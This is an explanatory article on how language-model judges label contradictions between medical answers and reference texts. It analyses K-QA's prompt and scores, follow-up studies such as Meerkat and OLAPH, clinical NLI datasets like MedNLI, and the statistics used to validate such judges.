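# Language models as judges of contradiction in medical question answering, and how they fail

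## What the judge is asked to decide

In medical question answering, a language model answers health questions in a paragraph or two of ordinary prose. A patient might ask whether two drugs are safe to take together, or a physician might ask which patients should have a heart valve replaced. To assess these answers, evaluators compare them with a source they trust more, such as physicians' answers, a clinical guideline, or the patient's own records. A second language model, called a judge, now does much of this comparison. It reads two texts and labels whether the first establishes the second, rules it out, or leaves it open.

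The main reason for using a model as a judge is to save time and money. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Mayo Clinic, describes human review as the bottleneck in evaluating medical AI, because it is slow and expensive and reviewers differ. In one study it covers, a judge scored a summary of a patient's records in 22 seconds, while physicians took around ten minutes. For *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), 25 clinicians checked 13,290 statements against hospital records, with three clinicians to each statement. This took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per label. By contrast, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, paid about $35 for 1,920 runs in which models wrote, checked and where necessary rewrote answers to cardiology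 questions.

### One statement at a time

A single label for a whole answer is not very informative, because a paragraph on ibuprofen may give the right dose but the wrong interval, and omit a warning. For this reason, *FActScore* (2023), an influential scoring method for general text, breaks a text into small factual pieces and reports the share that a chosen source supports. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, adds that with small pieces, raters don't need the subjective label "partly supported". It also lists the score's assumptions: whether the source supports a piece is beyond dispute, every piece matters equally, and the source's contents neither conflict nor overlap. All three hold less well in medicine, where, for example, a missing contraindication matters more than a missing brand name, and guidelines from different years disagree.

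A language model usually splits the answer into statements, sometimes with a clinician correcting it. Each statement has to make sense alone, so the "it" in "It can make you drowsy" must be replaced with the name of the drug. How finely to split an answer is a choice. Under the rules in *MedSNIP* (2026), a sentence in a consumer-health answer listing drowsiness, dizziness and confusion becomes three statements. An answer about a clinical case yields one statement per sentence by default, and chains of cause and effect are left whole. The same prompt forbids the splitter to correct claims that look wrong, since that would hide the errors the judge is meant to find.

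Careless splitting can also create errors. *K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of real patients' questions with physicians' answers, gives the example of high blood pressure in a diabetic patient, for whom its physicians recommend either an ACE inhibitor or an ARB (two classes of drug) but not both. If that advice is split into one statement for each drug class, a model's answer that recommends taking both will match each statement. The K-QA annotators therefore keep "either/or" and "if" sentences whole. Chung and colleagues found that their splitter had produced the statement that a heart ultrasound "showed no evidence of orbital cellulitis", an infection around the eye that a heart ultrasound cannot show. The original sentence listed several tests and findings, and the splitter paired them wrongly.

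Leaving sentences whole also causes problems, at least for clinicians' notes. In Chung and colleagues' data, 19.8% of sentences from human-written hospital summaries were vague, incomplete or otherwise made no checkable claim, compared with 0.4% of statements that a model extracted from the same summaries.

### The three labels

The labels come from natural language inference, an established task in language research. The premise is the text taken as given, and the hypothesis is the statement being judged against it. For example, the premise could be "You can take ibuprofen with food."

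- "It is fine to take ibuprofen with food." The premise **entails** this hypothesis: whoever accepts the first has to accept the second.
- "You must never take ibuprofen with food." The premise **contradicts** this one, since the two cannot both be true of the same patient.
- "Women in late pregnancy should avoid ibuprofen." The premise is **neutral** towards this one. It neither establishes the advice nor rules it out.

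The third hypothesis is sound medical advice, but the right label is still neutral, because the label describes how the two texts relate, regardless of whether either is true. A judge with a lot of medical knowledge may wrongly report entailment because the advice is correct, or contradiction because "you can take ibuprofen" reads like permission for everybody.

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave the scheme its present form in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed people a photo caption and asked them to write one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Romanov and Shivade (2018) gave clinicians the same task with sentences from patients' histories in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*. For "Patient has type II diabetes", their instructions give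 "Patient suffers from a chronic condition" as definitely true, "Patient has hypertension" as possibly true, and a statement that the patient has normal insulin levels without any medication as definitely false.

Romanov and Shivade told the clinicians to use the sentence, common sense and their knowledge of medicine, so the premise does not have to spell everything out. In one of the worked examples that Chung and colleagues give their judge, a heart that pumps out only 23% of its blood per beat supports the statement that the patient has severe cardiac disease. Medical knowledge helps to interpret the premise in that example, whereas knowledge about pregnancy would add a separate fact in the ibuprofen example. It is not always clear whether medical knowledge is interpreting the premise or adding to it, and clinicians disagree about some pairs.

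For two texts to contradict each other, they must also be about the same thing. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences, one reporting that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other only if they describe the same sinking. The photo captions mostly avoided this problem because both sentences described one scene. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, showed that models trained on such pairs assume a shared subject even where there is none. A medical judge making the same mistake would report a conflict between a dose for adults and a different dose for children.

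A prompt can define what counts as a contradiction. The prompt in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), a study of paired narratives, allows the label "conflict" only when two sentences concern the same specific fact and cannot both be true. Two sentences do not qualify if they are merely different, or if one is incomplete or less specific than the other.

### Which text is the premise

Evaluators can set up the comparison in either direction, and the choice decides what a neutral label means.

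In K-QA, the judge checks each statement in the physician's answer (the hypothesis) against the model's answer (the premise). Entailment means that the model's answer covers the statement, and neutral means that it omits the statement. Suppose the physician's answer has ten statements, of which the model's answer covers six, contradicts one and omits three. Coverage is 60%, with one contradiction. If the judge mistakes the three omissions for contradictions, coverage stays at 60% but the contradiction count rises to four, which makes a brief answer look dangerous. A judge with this fault would find ten contradictions in an empty answer, even though an empty answer contradicts nothing.

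This direction also leaves part of the answer unchecked. If the model invents a drug interaction unrelated to any of the physician's ten statements, the judge is not asked about it.

Other evaluators take the patient's record or a guideline as the premise and the model's claims as hypotheses. A neutral label then means that the claim is unsupported. The model may have made it up, or it may be true but absent from the passages the judge received. Masimov and colleagues report that surveys of hallucination call a claim intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if no source supports it. Comparing the claim with the source is enough to settle an intrinsic case, but an extrinsic one requires wider evidence or an expert. Checking claims in this direction misses omissions, and Chung and colleagues concede that their system cannot detect important information missing from a summary.

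Suppose again that there are ten statements, this time made by the model, and that the guideline supports seven, contradicts one and does not cover two. If the judge calls the last two contradictions, the share of supported statements stays at 70%, but the contradiction rate triples from 10% to 30%. If software acts on the verdicts, these errors can also change the answers. The system of Masimov and colleagues leaves unverifiable statements alone and sends refuted ones back for rewriting, so a false contradiction makes it alter a sentence that the guideline gave no reason to change.

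### Other names and coarser schemes

Few medical studies label their data entailment, contradiction and neutral, and the labels they use instead do not always mean the same thing. Masimov and colleagues' "supported", "refuted" and "unverifiable" match the three labels one for one. Chung and colleagues use "Supported", "Not Supported" and "Not Addressed", but their "Not Supported" covers both contradictions and statements that the record supports only in part, so treating it as a count of contradictions gives too high a number. They kept "Not Addressed" separate because it calls for a different response from the clinician. Such a statement may be a fabrication or new information that belongs in the chart.

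Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested whether the guideline quotes that models attach to their clinical claims support those claims. They used four labels: fully supported, partially supported, not supported and contradicted. For Claude Opus 5, the quotes at least partially supported 97.7% of claims but fully supported only 37.1%. An evaluator could publish either figure as the model's support rate.

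Schemes with two labels lose more information. The judge in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) returns 1 if the premise fully entails the hypothesis and 0 otherwise, so an invented diagnosis and a reversed one both get a 0. One prompt in *CLATTER* (2025) also merges these errors, but in two steps. The judge first labels each component of a claim as supported, contradicted or neutral, then labels the whole claim unsupported if any component is contradicted or neutral. K-QA's judge decides only whether there is a contradiction, and a separate question assesses coverage.

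| Labels | Used by | Distinction lost |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, refuted, unverifiable | Masimov and colleagues | None of the three |
| Refuted, accepted | Masimov and colleagues, when comparing two judges | Supported from unverifiable |
| Supported, Not Supported, Not Addressed | Chung and colleagues | Contradicted from partly supported |
| Fully, partially or not supported, contradicted | Zhang and colleagues | None of the three, but partial support is a label of its own |
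| Entailed (1), not entailed (0) | *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* | Contradicted from not addressed |
| Contradiction: True, False | Manes and colleagues | Entailed from neutral |

Merging labels tends to make a judge look better. When Chung and colleagues combined their two negative labels, "Not Supported" and "Not Addressed", agreement with clinicians on human-written summaries rose by 10 to 15%, only because the judge's confusions between the two no longer counted as errors.

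### When the chart has no entry

Suppose a patient's chart doesn't mention penicillin, but a model's summary includes the sentence "The patient is allergic to penicillin." The correct label depends on how one treats missing information. On an open-world reading, anything the text neither states nor implies is unknown, so the label is neutral. On a closed-world reading, anything missing is false, so the chart contradicts the summary. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) takes this distinction from database theory, where it goes back to the 1970s. The paper also describes a locally closed reading, on which missing information counts as false only for kinds of fact that somebody has declared complete. A hospital might reasonably treat its allergy list as closed and its notes on family history as open.

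Belardinelli and colleagues apply the three readings only after checking whether the stated facts and rules yield the statement, and then whether the text explicitly denies it. The entry "No Known Drug Allergies", which appears in the sample note that Chung and colleagues reproduce, is such a denial, and it contradicts a claim of penicillin allergy under all three readings.

The closed reading can also make an unsupported statement count as supported. If the summary includes "The patient has no penicillin allergy", a chart with no record of allergies entails that statement on the closed reading, but leaves it undecided on the open one. False support is the worse mistake when the patient is about to receive penicillin.

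Prompts need to specify which reading applies, and they do so in different ways. Masimov and colleagues state the open reading explicitly. Their label "refuted" requires a passage that clearly contradicts the claim, and "unverifiable" applies when the passages do not contain enough to judge. Chung and colleagues use an example. Their prompt pairs a record of allergies to latex and cefazolin, an antibiotic, with the statement that the patient is allergic to penicillin, and labels the pair "Not Addressed". A clinician could object that a list naming two allergies is probably meant to be complete.

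Yes-or-no prompts can cause confusion because the meaning of "False" depends on the question. Suppose the chart is empty. If the prompt asks whether the statement is true, answering "False" amounts to a closed reading, which treats anything missing from the chart as false. If the prompt asks whether the chart contradicts the statement, "False" is the correct answer under an open reading, which treats missing information as unknown.

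### Precision, recall and kappa

To find out how far they can trust a judge, researchers compare its labels with those of human reviewers, ideally clinicians. For contradictions, precision is the share of the judge's contradiction verdicts that the reviewers confirm. Recall is the share of the real contradictions that the judge reports. False alarms lower precision and misses lower recall. (The same words can describe an answer instead of a judge. An answer's precision is the share of its claims that the source supports, and its recall is the share of the reference statements that it covers.)

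A judge's precision and recall can differ widely. Chen and colleagues assembled 1,143 pairs of general-knowledge claims and Wikipedia sentences, of which 66 were real contradictions. A model trained on five inference datasets found 61 of the 66, a recall of 92%, but it reported about 387 contradictions, so its precision was 16%. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a large language model, reported about 106, of which 39 were correct, so its precision was 37% and its recall 59%. Both models are long out of date, and the pairs were unusually hard because Chen and colleagues chose them from cases where another model had reported a relation between a claim and a sentence from the wrong page.

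Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all pairs that are truly contradictory. If a judge catches 90% of contradictions and wrongly flags 5% of other pairs, then in a set of 1,000 pairs with 100 contradictions, it flags 90 pairs correctly and 45 wrongly, for a precision of 67%. If only 10 of the 1,000 pairs are contradictions, the same judge flags 9 correctly and about 50 wrongly, and its precision falls to 15%.

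Plain agreement between two raters has a related weakness, because raters who both use a label rarely will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pairs on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is what chance would give. Suppose two raters each call 10% of pairs contradictory and agree on 90%. By chance, both would say "contradictory" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of pairs and "not contradictory" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so p_e is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. On the scale that Masimov and colleagues use, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate.

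Two raters can agree on 90% of pairs and still have only a modest kappa. If each flags ten of 100 pairs as contradictions and they disagree on ten, then they both flag five, and each flags five that the other does not. If one rater is the judge and the other a clinician, the judge's precision and recall on contradictions are both 50%. A judge that never reported a contradiction would also agree with this clinician on 90 of the 100 pairs, but its kappa would be zero.

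## How one medical benchmark built its judge: the K-QA prompt and scores

Manes and colleagues released K-QA in January 2024 with GPT-4 as the judge. They published the prompt behind its contradiction count, and later studies adopted the method. GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so the scores are out of date. The prompt and the arithmetic are still worth studying, because a newer judge given the same instructions would face the same ambiguities.

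### From 201 answers to 1,589 statements

The questions in K-QA come from patients' text conversations on K Health, a commercial online medical care platform where most of the paper's authors worked. K-QA contains 1,212 questions that make sense without the patient's history. Six physicians answered 201 of these for lay readers, and a seventh reviewed their drafts. The physicians could consult sources such as PubMed, but not generative AI. The answers average 89 words, and writing them took about 400 hours.

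GPT-4 then proposed how to split each answer into statements, and six other doctors corrected, removed or added statements in 6.86% of cases. This produced 1,589 statements, about eight per answer.

The same doctors marked each statement as either Must Have or Nice to Have. The 892 Must Have statements are things a patient needs to hear, such as a contraindication for a drug. The other 697 are helpful but not clinically crucial. One physician's answer on whether ringworm itches yielded four statements. Three were Must Have, and the fourth, a fact about ringworm unrelated to itching, was Nice to Have. The doctors settled these marks by discussion, so there are no independent ratings from which to measure their agreement.

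### Comprehensiveness and hallucination rate

Write P for the model's answer to a question (the premise), M for the Must Have statements on that question, and S for all the statements on it (the hypotheses). The two scores are:

Comp(P) = (number of statements in M that P entails) / (number of statements in M)

Hall(P) = number of statements in S that P contradicts

Comp, or comprehensiveness, is a proportion, while Hall is a count, although Manes and colleagues call it the hallucination rate. Nice to Have statements affect only Hall, so including one doesn't improve an answer's scores, but contradicting one makes its Hall score worse.

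Manes and colleagues give the example of a patient who asks about taking Buspar, an anxiety drug, with Zoloft, an antidepressant. The physician states that the combination may increase the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction. The model answers that there are no known major interactions. This answer contradicts the physician's one statement and entails none of the Must Have statements, so Hall is 1 and Comp is 0. Manes and colleagues suspect that public medical sources didn't mention the interaction and that the model took this as a sign of safety. If so, the answering model made the same closed-world mistake that evaluators worry judges will make.

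An empty answer contradicts nothing, so it gets a hallucination rate of zero, as Manes and colleagues acknowledge. So does a reply of "I don't know". GPT-3.5, restricted to a set of retrieved medical pages, declined to answer 11% of the questions, and each refusal counted as free of hallucinations. A low hallucination rate is therefore reassuring only alongside a high comprehensiveness score.

The published table gives hallucination rates without a unit, but they appear to be contradictions per hundred questions. The system with the fewest contradictions, GPT-3.5 with three worked examples in its prompt and retrieved medical pages, has a rate of 15.4. Manes and colleagues describe this as roughly 30 contradicted statements out of 1,500, which fits 31 contradictions over 201 questions, or 15.4 per hundred. The rate cannot be a percentage of statements, because 15.4% of 1,589 statements would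 be 245. The other twelve rates also correspond to whole numbers of contradictions over 201 questions. The last two columns below rely on this inference.

| System | Comp (%) | Hall, as published | Implied contradictions | Share of the 1,589 statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAlpaca 7B | 31.4 | 56.7 | 114 | 7.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 47.6 | 28.4 | 57 | 3.6% |
| GPT-4 | 57.5 | 23.9 | 48 | 3.0% |
| GPT-4 with worked examples | 67.7 | 25.4 | 51 | 3.2% |
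| GPT-3.5 with worked examples and retrieval | 62.9 | 15.4 | 31 | 2.0% |

### The contradiction prompt

The judge receives the patient's question, the model's answer and one of the physicians' statements. It reasons step by step about whether the answer "effectively contradicts" the statement, then ends with "True" or "False". The word "effectively" allows the judge to count conflicts that are not strictly logical.

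Two other rules, by contrast, make the judge less likely to report a contradiction. The first requires the judge to answer "False" if the texts are unrelated or if there isn't enough evidence to decide. This is an open-world rule, and newer prompts include similar ones. In *Med-CoReasoner* (2026), for instance, the judge treats a detail it cannot verify from the reference answer as uncertain rather than incorrect. The second rule covers omissions from the model's answer. If the hypothesis mentions an "entity", such as a vaccine or a symptom, that the premise does not rule out, the judge must again answer "False".

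The second rule suits medical answers because many of them contain lists, few of which are meant to be complete. One of the prompt's four worked examples applies it to a 25-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen. The premise is that potential causes "include" an ovarian cyst and an ectopic pregnancy, and the hypothesis is that appendicitis could be a cause. The premise leaves appendicitis out but does not exclude it, so the example's answer is "False". If the premise had listed these as the only possible causes, the right answer would be "True". Leaving out appendicitis could be a serious failing in an answer to this patient, but it is an omission, not a contradiction, and K-QA penalises it through comprehensiveness if the statement is a Must Have.

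A second example is harder to accept. The premise advises people with diabetes to limit sweets to once or twice a week, and the hypothesis is "It is recommended that diabetics avoid sweets." The example's stated reasoning is that the premise allows sweets and the hypothesis prohibits them, so the answer is "True".

However, the hypothesis recommends avoiding sweets, which is weaker than prohibiting them. In everyday health advice, "avoid" often means "have as little as you can", which is compatible with the premise. Even if it means "never eat", a patient who never eats sweets stays within the limit of two a week and so follows both pieces of advice. Any conflict comes from the premise's implication that an occasional dessert is fine. A reader who gives weight to that implication and reads "avoid" as "never eat" can reasonably call the pair a contradiction, but under the strict definition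 of contradiction, neutral is at least as defensible.

Medical advice often differs in strictness this way. For example, one source may tell patients to cut down on alcohol while taking a drug, and another may tell them to avoid it. If the judge generalises from the sweets example, it will count many such differences as contradictions. Manes and colleagues did not compare the prompt with and without the example, so their results don't show how much the example matters.

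The third example, also "True", is clearer. The premise is that seeing a doctor is important if a headache lasts more than a few days, and the hypothesis is that such a headache is no cause for concern.

In the fourth example, a patient asks what a "trich test" is for. The premise gives two possibilities, a test for the parasitic infection trichomoniasis and an examination of plucked hairs. The hypothesis describes trichomoniasis as an infection "that can cause your symptoms". The supplied reasoning concludes that the premise entails the hypothesis and that the answer is "False", which is consistent because "False" means there is no contradiction. The entailment is doubtful, since the premise does not mention the patient's symptoms, but this does not affect the answer because entailed and neutral statements both get "False".

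Two of the prompt's four examples are contradictions, with the answer "True", whereas the judge found contradictions in only 2% to 7% of statements in the published results. The higher proportion in the prompt could lead a judge to label too many statements as contradictions. This too is a conjecture that Manes and colleagues did not test.

### Two questions and four outcomes

Comprehensiveness depends on a separate question about entailment, but the paper's appendix does not include the prompt for it. The code repository's description, reproduced in the *K-QA Benchmark* entry of Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source software, does not include it either. The description explains how to run the evaluation script and which scores the script computes. The table below assumes the simplest design, a second yes-or-no question on whether the premise entails the hypothesis.

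| Does the answer entail the statement? | Does it contradict the statement? | Label | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | Entailment | Counts towards Comp if Must Have |
| False | False | Neutral | Lowers Comp if Must Have, leaves Hall alone |
| False | True | Contradiction | Lowers Comp if Must Have, adds 1 to Hall |
| True | True | None, as the verdicts conflict | Counts as both covered and contradicted |

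"False" means "not entailed" in the first column and "not contradicted" in the second. It doesn't mean that the hypothesis is false in either column. The hypothesis is a physician's statement, which the benchmark assumes is correct.

Defaulting to "False" therefore favors the model's answer on the contradiction question and counts against it on the entailment question. When both questions default to "False", the statement gets the neutral label, which is right for a statement that the answer doesn't address.

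The result in the last row of the table can arise in two ways. The judge may be inconsistent, since it answers each question separately. Or the model's answer may contradict itself, for example by calling a drug safe in pregnancy in one paragraph and advising pregnant women against it in the next. A single question with three possible labels would force the judge to choose one.

The two-question design also gives the judge more work. Scoring one system takes 892 entailment questions and 1,589 contradiction questions, or 2,481 in all if the judge handles each separately. Scoring all thirteen systems in the published table that way takes about 32,000. Manes and colleagues list cost among the method's limitations.

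### Agreement with three physicians

To check the judge, Manes and colleagues drew 50 questions with the tested models' answers. Three physicians labelled each of the 402 accompanying statements as entailed, neutral or contradicted. On average, any two physicians agreed on 83.2% of the statements. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.70. The judge agreed with the physicians' majority vote on 83.0% of the statements, and from this Manes and colleagues conclude that it can perform comparably to human annotators.

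The first figure of 83% measures agreement between pairs of physicians, while the second measures the judge's agreement with the majority vote of three physicians. If at least two physicians agreed on every statement, pairwise agreement of 83.2% implies that all three agreed on about 75% of statements and split two to one on the rest. An average physician would then side with the majority on about 92% of statements, compared with 83.0% for the judge. This comparison somewhat favours the physicians, since each one's vote helps to form the majority, but it still suggests that the judge is a weaker rater than a physician.

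The larger problem for contradictions is that neither the paper nor the repository's description reports agreement by label. The judge disagreed with the majority on about 68 of the 402 statements. All 68 could be confusions between entailment and neutral, which would affect only comprehensiveness, or many could be false contradictions. If contradictions were as common in this sample as in the published results, it contained between 8 and 29, and a judge that missed every one would lose at most about seven percentage points of agreement. Manes and colleagues also don't explain how they turned two true-or-false verdicts into one of three labels for this comparison.

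According to Ecosyste.ms, the repository includes a file of almost 400 statements with the three physicians' labels, for anyone who wants to find the judge closest to the physicians' majority vote. Running a judge on that file would be an easy way to estimate its precision and recall for contradictions, but both estimates would be rough because the file contains so few contradictions.

### How many of the 31 contradictions are real?

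Because contradictions are rare, a few false alarms can change the hallucination rate substantially. If all 31 contradictions reported for the best system are real, a slightly worse judge that also flagged 1% of the other 1,558 statements would add about 16 false alarms and raise the rate from 15.4 to 23.4. That is the published rate for GPT-3.5 with worked examples but without retrieval, so the benefit that Manes and colleagues attribute to retrieval in this comparison amounts to 16 statements. False alarms would cancel out if they affected both systems equally, but the effect may differ because the answers with retrieval were more than twice as long, and a judge may misread long answers more or less often than short ones.

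Some of the 31 contradictions the judge reported may be false. If it caught every real contradiction but also flagged 1% of the other statements, about 16 of the 31 would be false, for a precision of about one half. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, false alarms alone would account for all 31. The validation does not rule out a rate that high. The judge disagreed with the physicians about 68 times, and if just one in ten of those disagreements was a false contradiction, its false-alarm rate in that sample was nearly 2%.

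The same errors matter less for a poor system such as MedAlpaca, where a false-alarm rate of 1% would account for only about 15 of the 114 reported contradictions. As models improve, real contradictions become rarer, so each reported contradiction is less likely to be real unless the judge also improves.

Manes and colleagues also suggest that larger GPT models hallucinate more. GPT-4 had 4 more contradictions than GPT-3.5 with worked examples, 10 more with retrieval, and 18 more with both, but 8 fewer with neither. Apart from the gap of 18, these differences are smaller than the number of false alarms that a 1% error rate would produce. GPT-4 was also judging its own answers in half of each comparison, and Manes and colleagues do not report whether that affected its verdicts.

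### Meerkat and OLAPH

Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Small Language Models Learn Enhanced Reasoning Skills from Medical Textbooks*, used K-QA to test Meerkat, a family of open medical models. They reused its evaluation script and prompt, with a November 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge, but changed the second score. They scored an answer's factuality as 0 if it contradicted any of the physicians' statements and 1 otherwise, and reported the average over all 201 questions.

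Under this rule, a single false alarm makes the whole answer fail. If each answer has eight statements and the false-alarm rate is 1%, a flawless answer has about an 8% chance of failing (1 − 0.99^8). A model that never contradicted a physician would then score about 92, close to GPT-4's published factuality of 92.5. Nobody has measured this judge's false-alarm rate, so the match could be a coincidence, but even a 1% rate would leave little room for the score to tell good models apart. The 7-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter Meerkat models both scored 89.6. Kim and colleagues infer from the gap between Meerkat and GPT-4 that hallucination remains a challenge for small models. That gap is six answers, since each Meerkat model failed on 21 and GPT-4 failed on 15.

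Med-Alpaca, an older medical model, covered only 6.8% of the Must Have statements, yet it got a high factuality score because its replies were often irrelevant to the question. K-QA leaves that factuality score out of its table.

Three models with the same names appear in both papers, but their coverage is much higher in the Meerkat paper. GPT-4 scores 57.5% in K-QA and 81.0% in the Meerkat paper, GPT-3.5 scores 56.2% and 71.4%, and Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model scores 47.6% and 62.4%. Both papers used the same questions, statements and script. However, the judge may have been a different version of GPT-4, and the models may also have been different versions or received different instructions for answering. The published details don't show which of these caused the difference, so scores from the two papers are not comparable.

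Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2024) departed further from K-QA in *OLAPH*. They extended the Must Have and Nice to Have statements to other collections of health questions, using GPT-4 to write the statements and, where there was no expert answer, the answer as well. Where GPT-4 wrote the answer, a contradiction is a conflict with GPT-4 rather than with a doctor. They reported contradictions as a percentage of the statements. To save money, they replaced the GPT judge with BioBERT, a much smaller model of biomedical text that they had trained on sentence pairs with the three standard labels.

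OLAPH's results suggest that this setup counted omissions as contradictions. On K-QA's questions, the hallucination and comprehensiveness percentages for each of the five open models tested add up to between 100.6 and 103.2. The sum can exceed 100 because the two percentages have slightly different denominators. But if many statements were neutral, as one would expect with brief answers, the sum should be well below 100, because neutral statements count towards neither percentage. In the original K-QA results, answers from Mistral's model entailed 47.6% of the Must Have statements and contradicted 3.6% of all statements, compared with 58.2% and 42.4% for a model of the same name in OLAPH.

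Jeong and colleagues give a sample answer in which a model, asked whether bulging eyes can be corrected, replied only with a reference to a page in a medical textbook. This answer is nearly empty, so under the K-QA definitions it should score zero for both coverage and contradictions. They report a factuality score of −46.67, which they calculate by subtracting the hallucination percentage from the comprehensiveness percentage. Since comprehensiveness cannot be negative, their setup must have counted at least 46.67% of the statements as contradicted by a page reference.

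Either BioBERT labelled neutral pairs as contradictions, or the software counted all non-entailed statements as contradictions. The published figures fit both explanations. BioBERT was trained on pairs of short sentences, and a premise that is a whole answer or a page reference is unlike anything it was trained on.

The error matters beyond the evaluation because Jeong and colleagues also used the score to train models. They had each model write several answers to a question, ranked the answers by a combination of scores that included factuality, and trained the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones. If hallucination is roughly 100 minus comprehensiveness, subtracting it counts comprehensiveness twice. The training would then reward more comprehensive answers without a separate signal for whether they contradict the reference.

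### Human judges on K-QA questions

A more recent study, *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), kept K-QA's statements but used human judges. Medical residents and fellows assessed two models' answers to 100 of the K-QA questions and 100 exam-style questions. They judged whether each answer covered the must-have statements and, separately, whether each statement in the answer was factually correct. The second task catches invented claims that the original K-QA scores miss.

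Agreement was 0.742 for coverage but only 0.512 for factual correctness. Both figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. The gap suggests that a single clinician's verdict is a less reliable standard for errors than for omissions. The lower figure doesn't directly measure agreement on contradiction labels, though, because judging whether a statement is correct is different from judging whether it contradicts a given text.

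## Tests on clinical sentence pairs with known labels

The K-QA validation shows how often the judge disagreed with physicians, but not which labels it confused. Researchers can find that out by running the judge on premise-hypothesis pairs whose correct labels they already know and counting each type of error, such as neutral pairs labelled as contradictions or contradictions the judge missed.

A judge's score on these pairs is much less informative about how it will behave on long answers that contain few contradictions. Most test pairs are single sentences, and most test sets contain about as many contradictions as neutral pairs. The hypothetical judge whose precision fell to 15% when only one pair in 100 was a contradiction would have 90% precision on a set with equal numbers of each label.

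### Pairs written by clinicians

The premises in MedNLI, a 2018 dataset by Romanov and Shivade, are sentences from the Past Medical History sections of MIMIC-III, a database of de-identified hospital records. For each of the 4,683 premises, clinicians wrote one hypothesis for each of three labels, producing 14,049 pairs. The premises average 20 words and the hypotheses about six, whereas a physician's answer in K-QA averages 89 words.

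Each pair's label is the one its writer intended. Romanov and Shivade didn't have the time or money to get a second opinion on every pair, but in a pilot, two radiologists labelled each other's work, a total of 552 pairs. Their kappa was 0.78, which corresponds to agreement on about 85% of pairs if the three labels are equally common. Most disagreements were between "definitely true" and "maybe true". One radiologist would think of what generally holds and the other of an exception, such as a patient who was lying or pregnant.

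The models of the time had similar trouble. The best baseline model labelled 73.5% of the test pairs correctly. Neutral was the hardest label for all of the models, and most errors confused neutral with entailment. For example, most models labelled "No known sick contacts" as entailing "No recent travel". When Romanov and Shivade gave the models information about how medical concepts are related, most of the improvement came from neutral pairs, and the models had previously labelled 87% of those corrected pairs as entailment. False contradictions also occurred, but less often than false entailments. Most models labelled a white blood cell count of 12 as contradicting "WBC slightly elevated", which it in fact supports.

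### Guessing the label without the premise

A high score on MedNLI doesn't prove that a model compared the two sentences. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 62.6% of the test pairs correctly without seeing the premises, compared with 33.3% for guessing. It did best on contradictions. Out of 474 test pairs for each label, it identified 345 contradictions, 290 neutral pairs and 255 entailments.

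The clues come from the clinicians' writing habits. MIMIC-III covers intensive care, so a clinician who needed a false statement about a patient could often just write that nothing was wrong. Phrases such as "normal creatinine", "normal head CT" and "no history of cancer" therefore point to contradiction. Herlihy and Rudinger searched for pairs that fitted an "everything is fine" pattern and found that 83.8% were contradictions. Neutral hypotheses often mention common conditions and behaviours, such as obesity and smoking, and entailed ones often restate the premise in general terms, such as by calling a particular drug an antibiotic.

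These habits inflate the scores of models trained on MedNLI, since a model can learn the phrases instead of comparing the two sentences. A score of 90% is 57 points above guessing, but only 27 points above a classifier given only the hypothesis. To find pairs without such clues, Herlihy and Rudinger repeatedly trained groups of 64 simple classifiers and removed the pairs that the classifiers labelled correctly most often. On the remaining difficult pairs, the hypothesis-only classifier's accuracy fell from 63% to 40%, compared with 37% for always choosing the most common label.

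The same shortcut could make a judge report false contradictions. A judge that has learned to associate "normal" with contradiction may flag "The patient's kidney function is normal" against a record that never mentions the kidneys. A language model that hasn't been trained on MedNLI is less likely to have learned this shortcut, but it may still make the same error if it infers that a very sick patient probably has abnormal results. Herlihy and Rudinger did not test either possibility.

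### From GPT-4 to the models of 2026

By 2023, a general-purpose model could outperform specialised ones on clinical inference without task-specific training. In *Exploring the Boundaries of GPT-4 in Radiology*, Liu, Hyland and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on RadNLI, a set of 480 sentence pairs from radiology. They measured macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the three labels and averages the results. GPT-4 scored 89.2 when they had it reason step by step and took the majority answer from five runs. The best earlier model, which had been adapted to radiology, scored 79.8.

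Step-by-step reasoning helped with some neutral pairs. When prompted for only the label, GPT-4 classified "The lungs are clear" as entailing "The lungs are well expanded". When it reasoned first, its reasoning included the point that lungs can be clear without being well expanded, and it classified the pair as neutral.

Liu and colleagues then examined the 45 pairs on which GPT-4's answer differed from the official label, with a radiologist reviewing those that needed expert knowledge:

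| Type of error | Pairs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | 13 | GPT-4 looked for a paraphrase instead of an entailment, or reversed the direction of the entailment |
| Label noise | 18 | The official label was arguably wrong and GPT-4 arguably right |
| Domain | 14 | GPT-4 missed a point of radiology, such as that "unchanged" does not mean "normal" |

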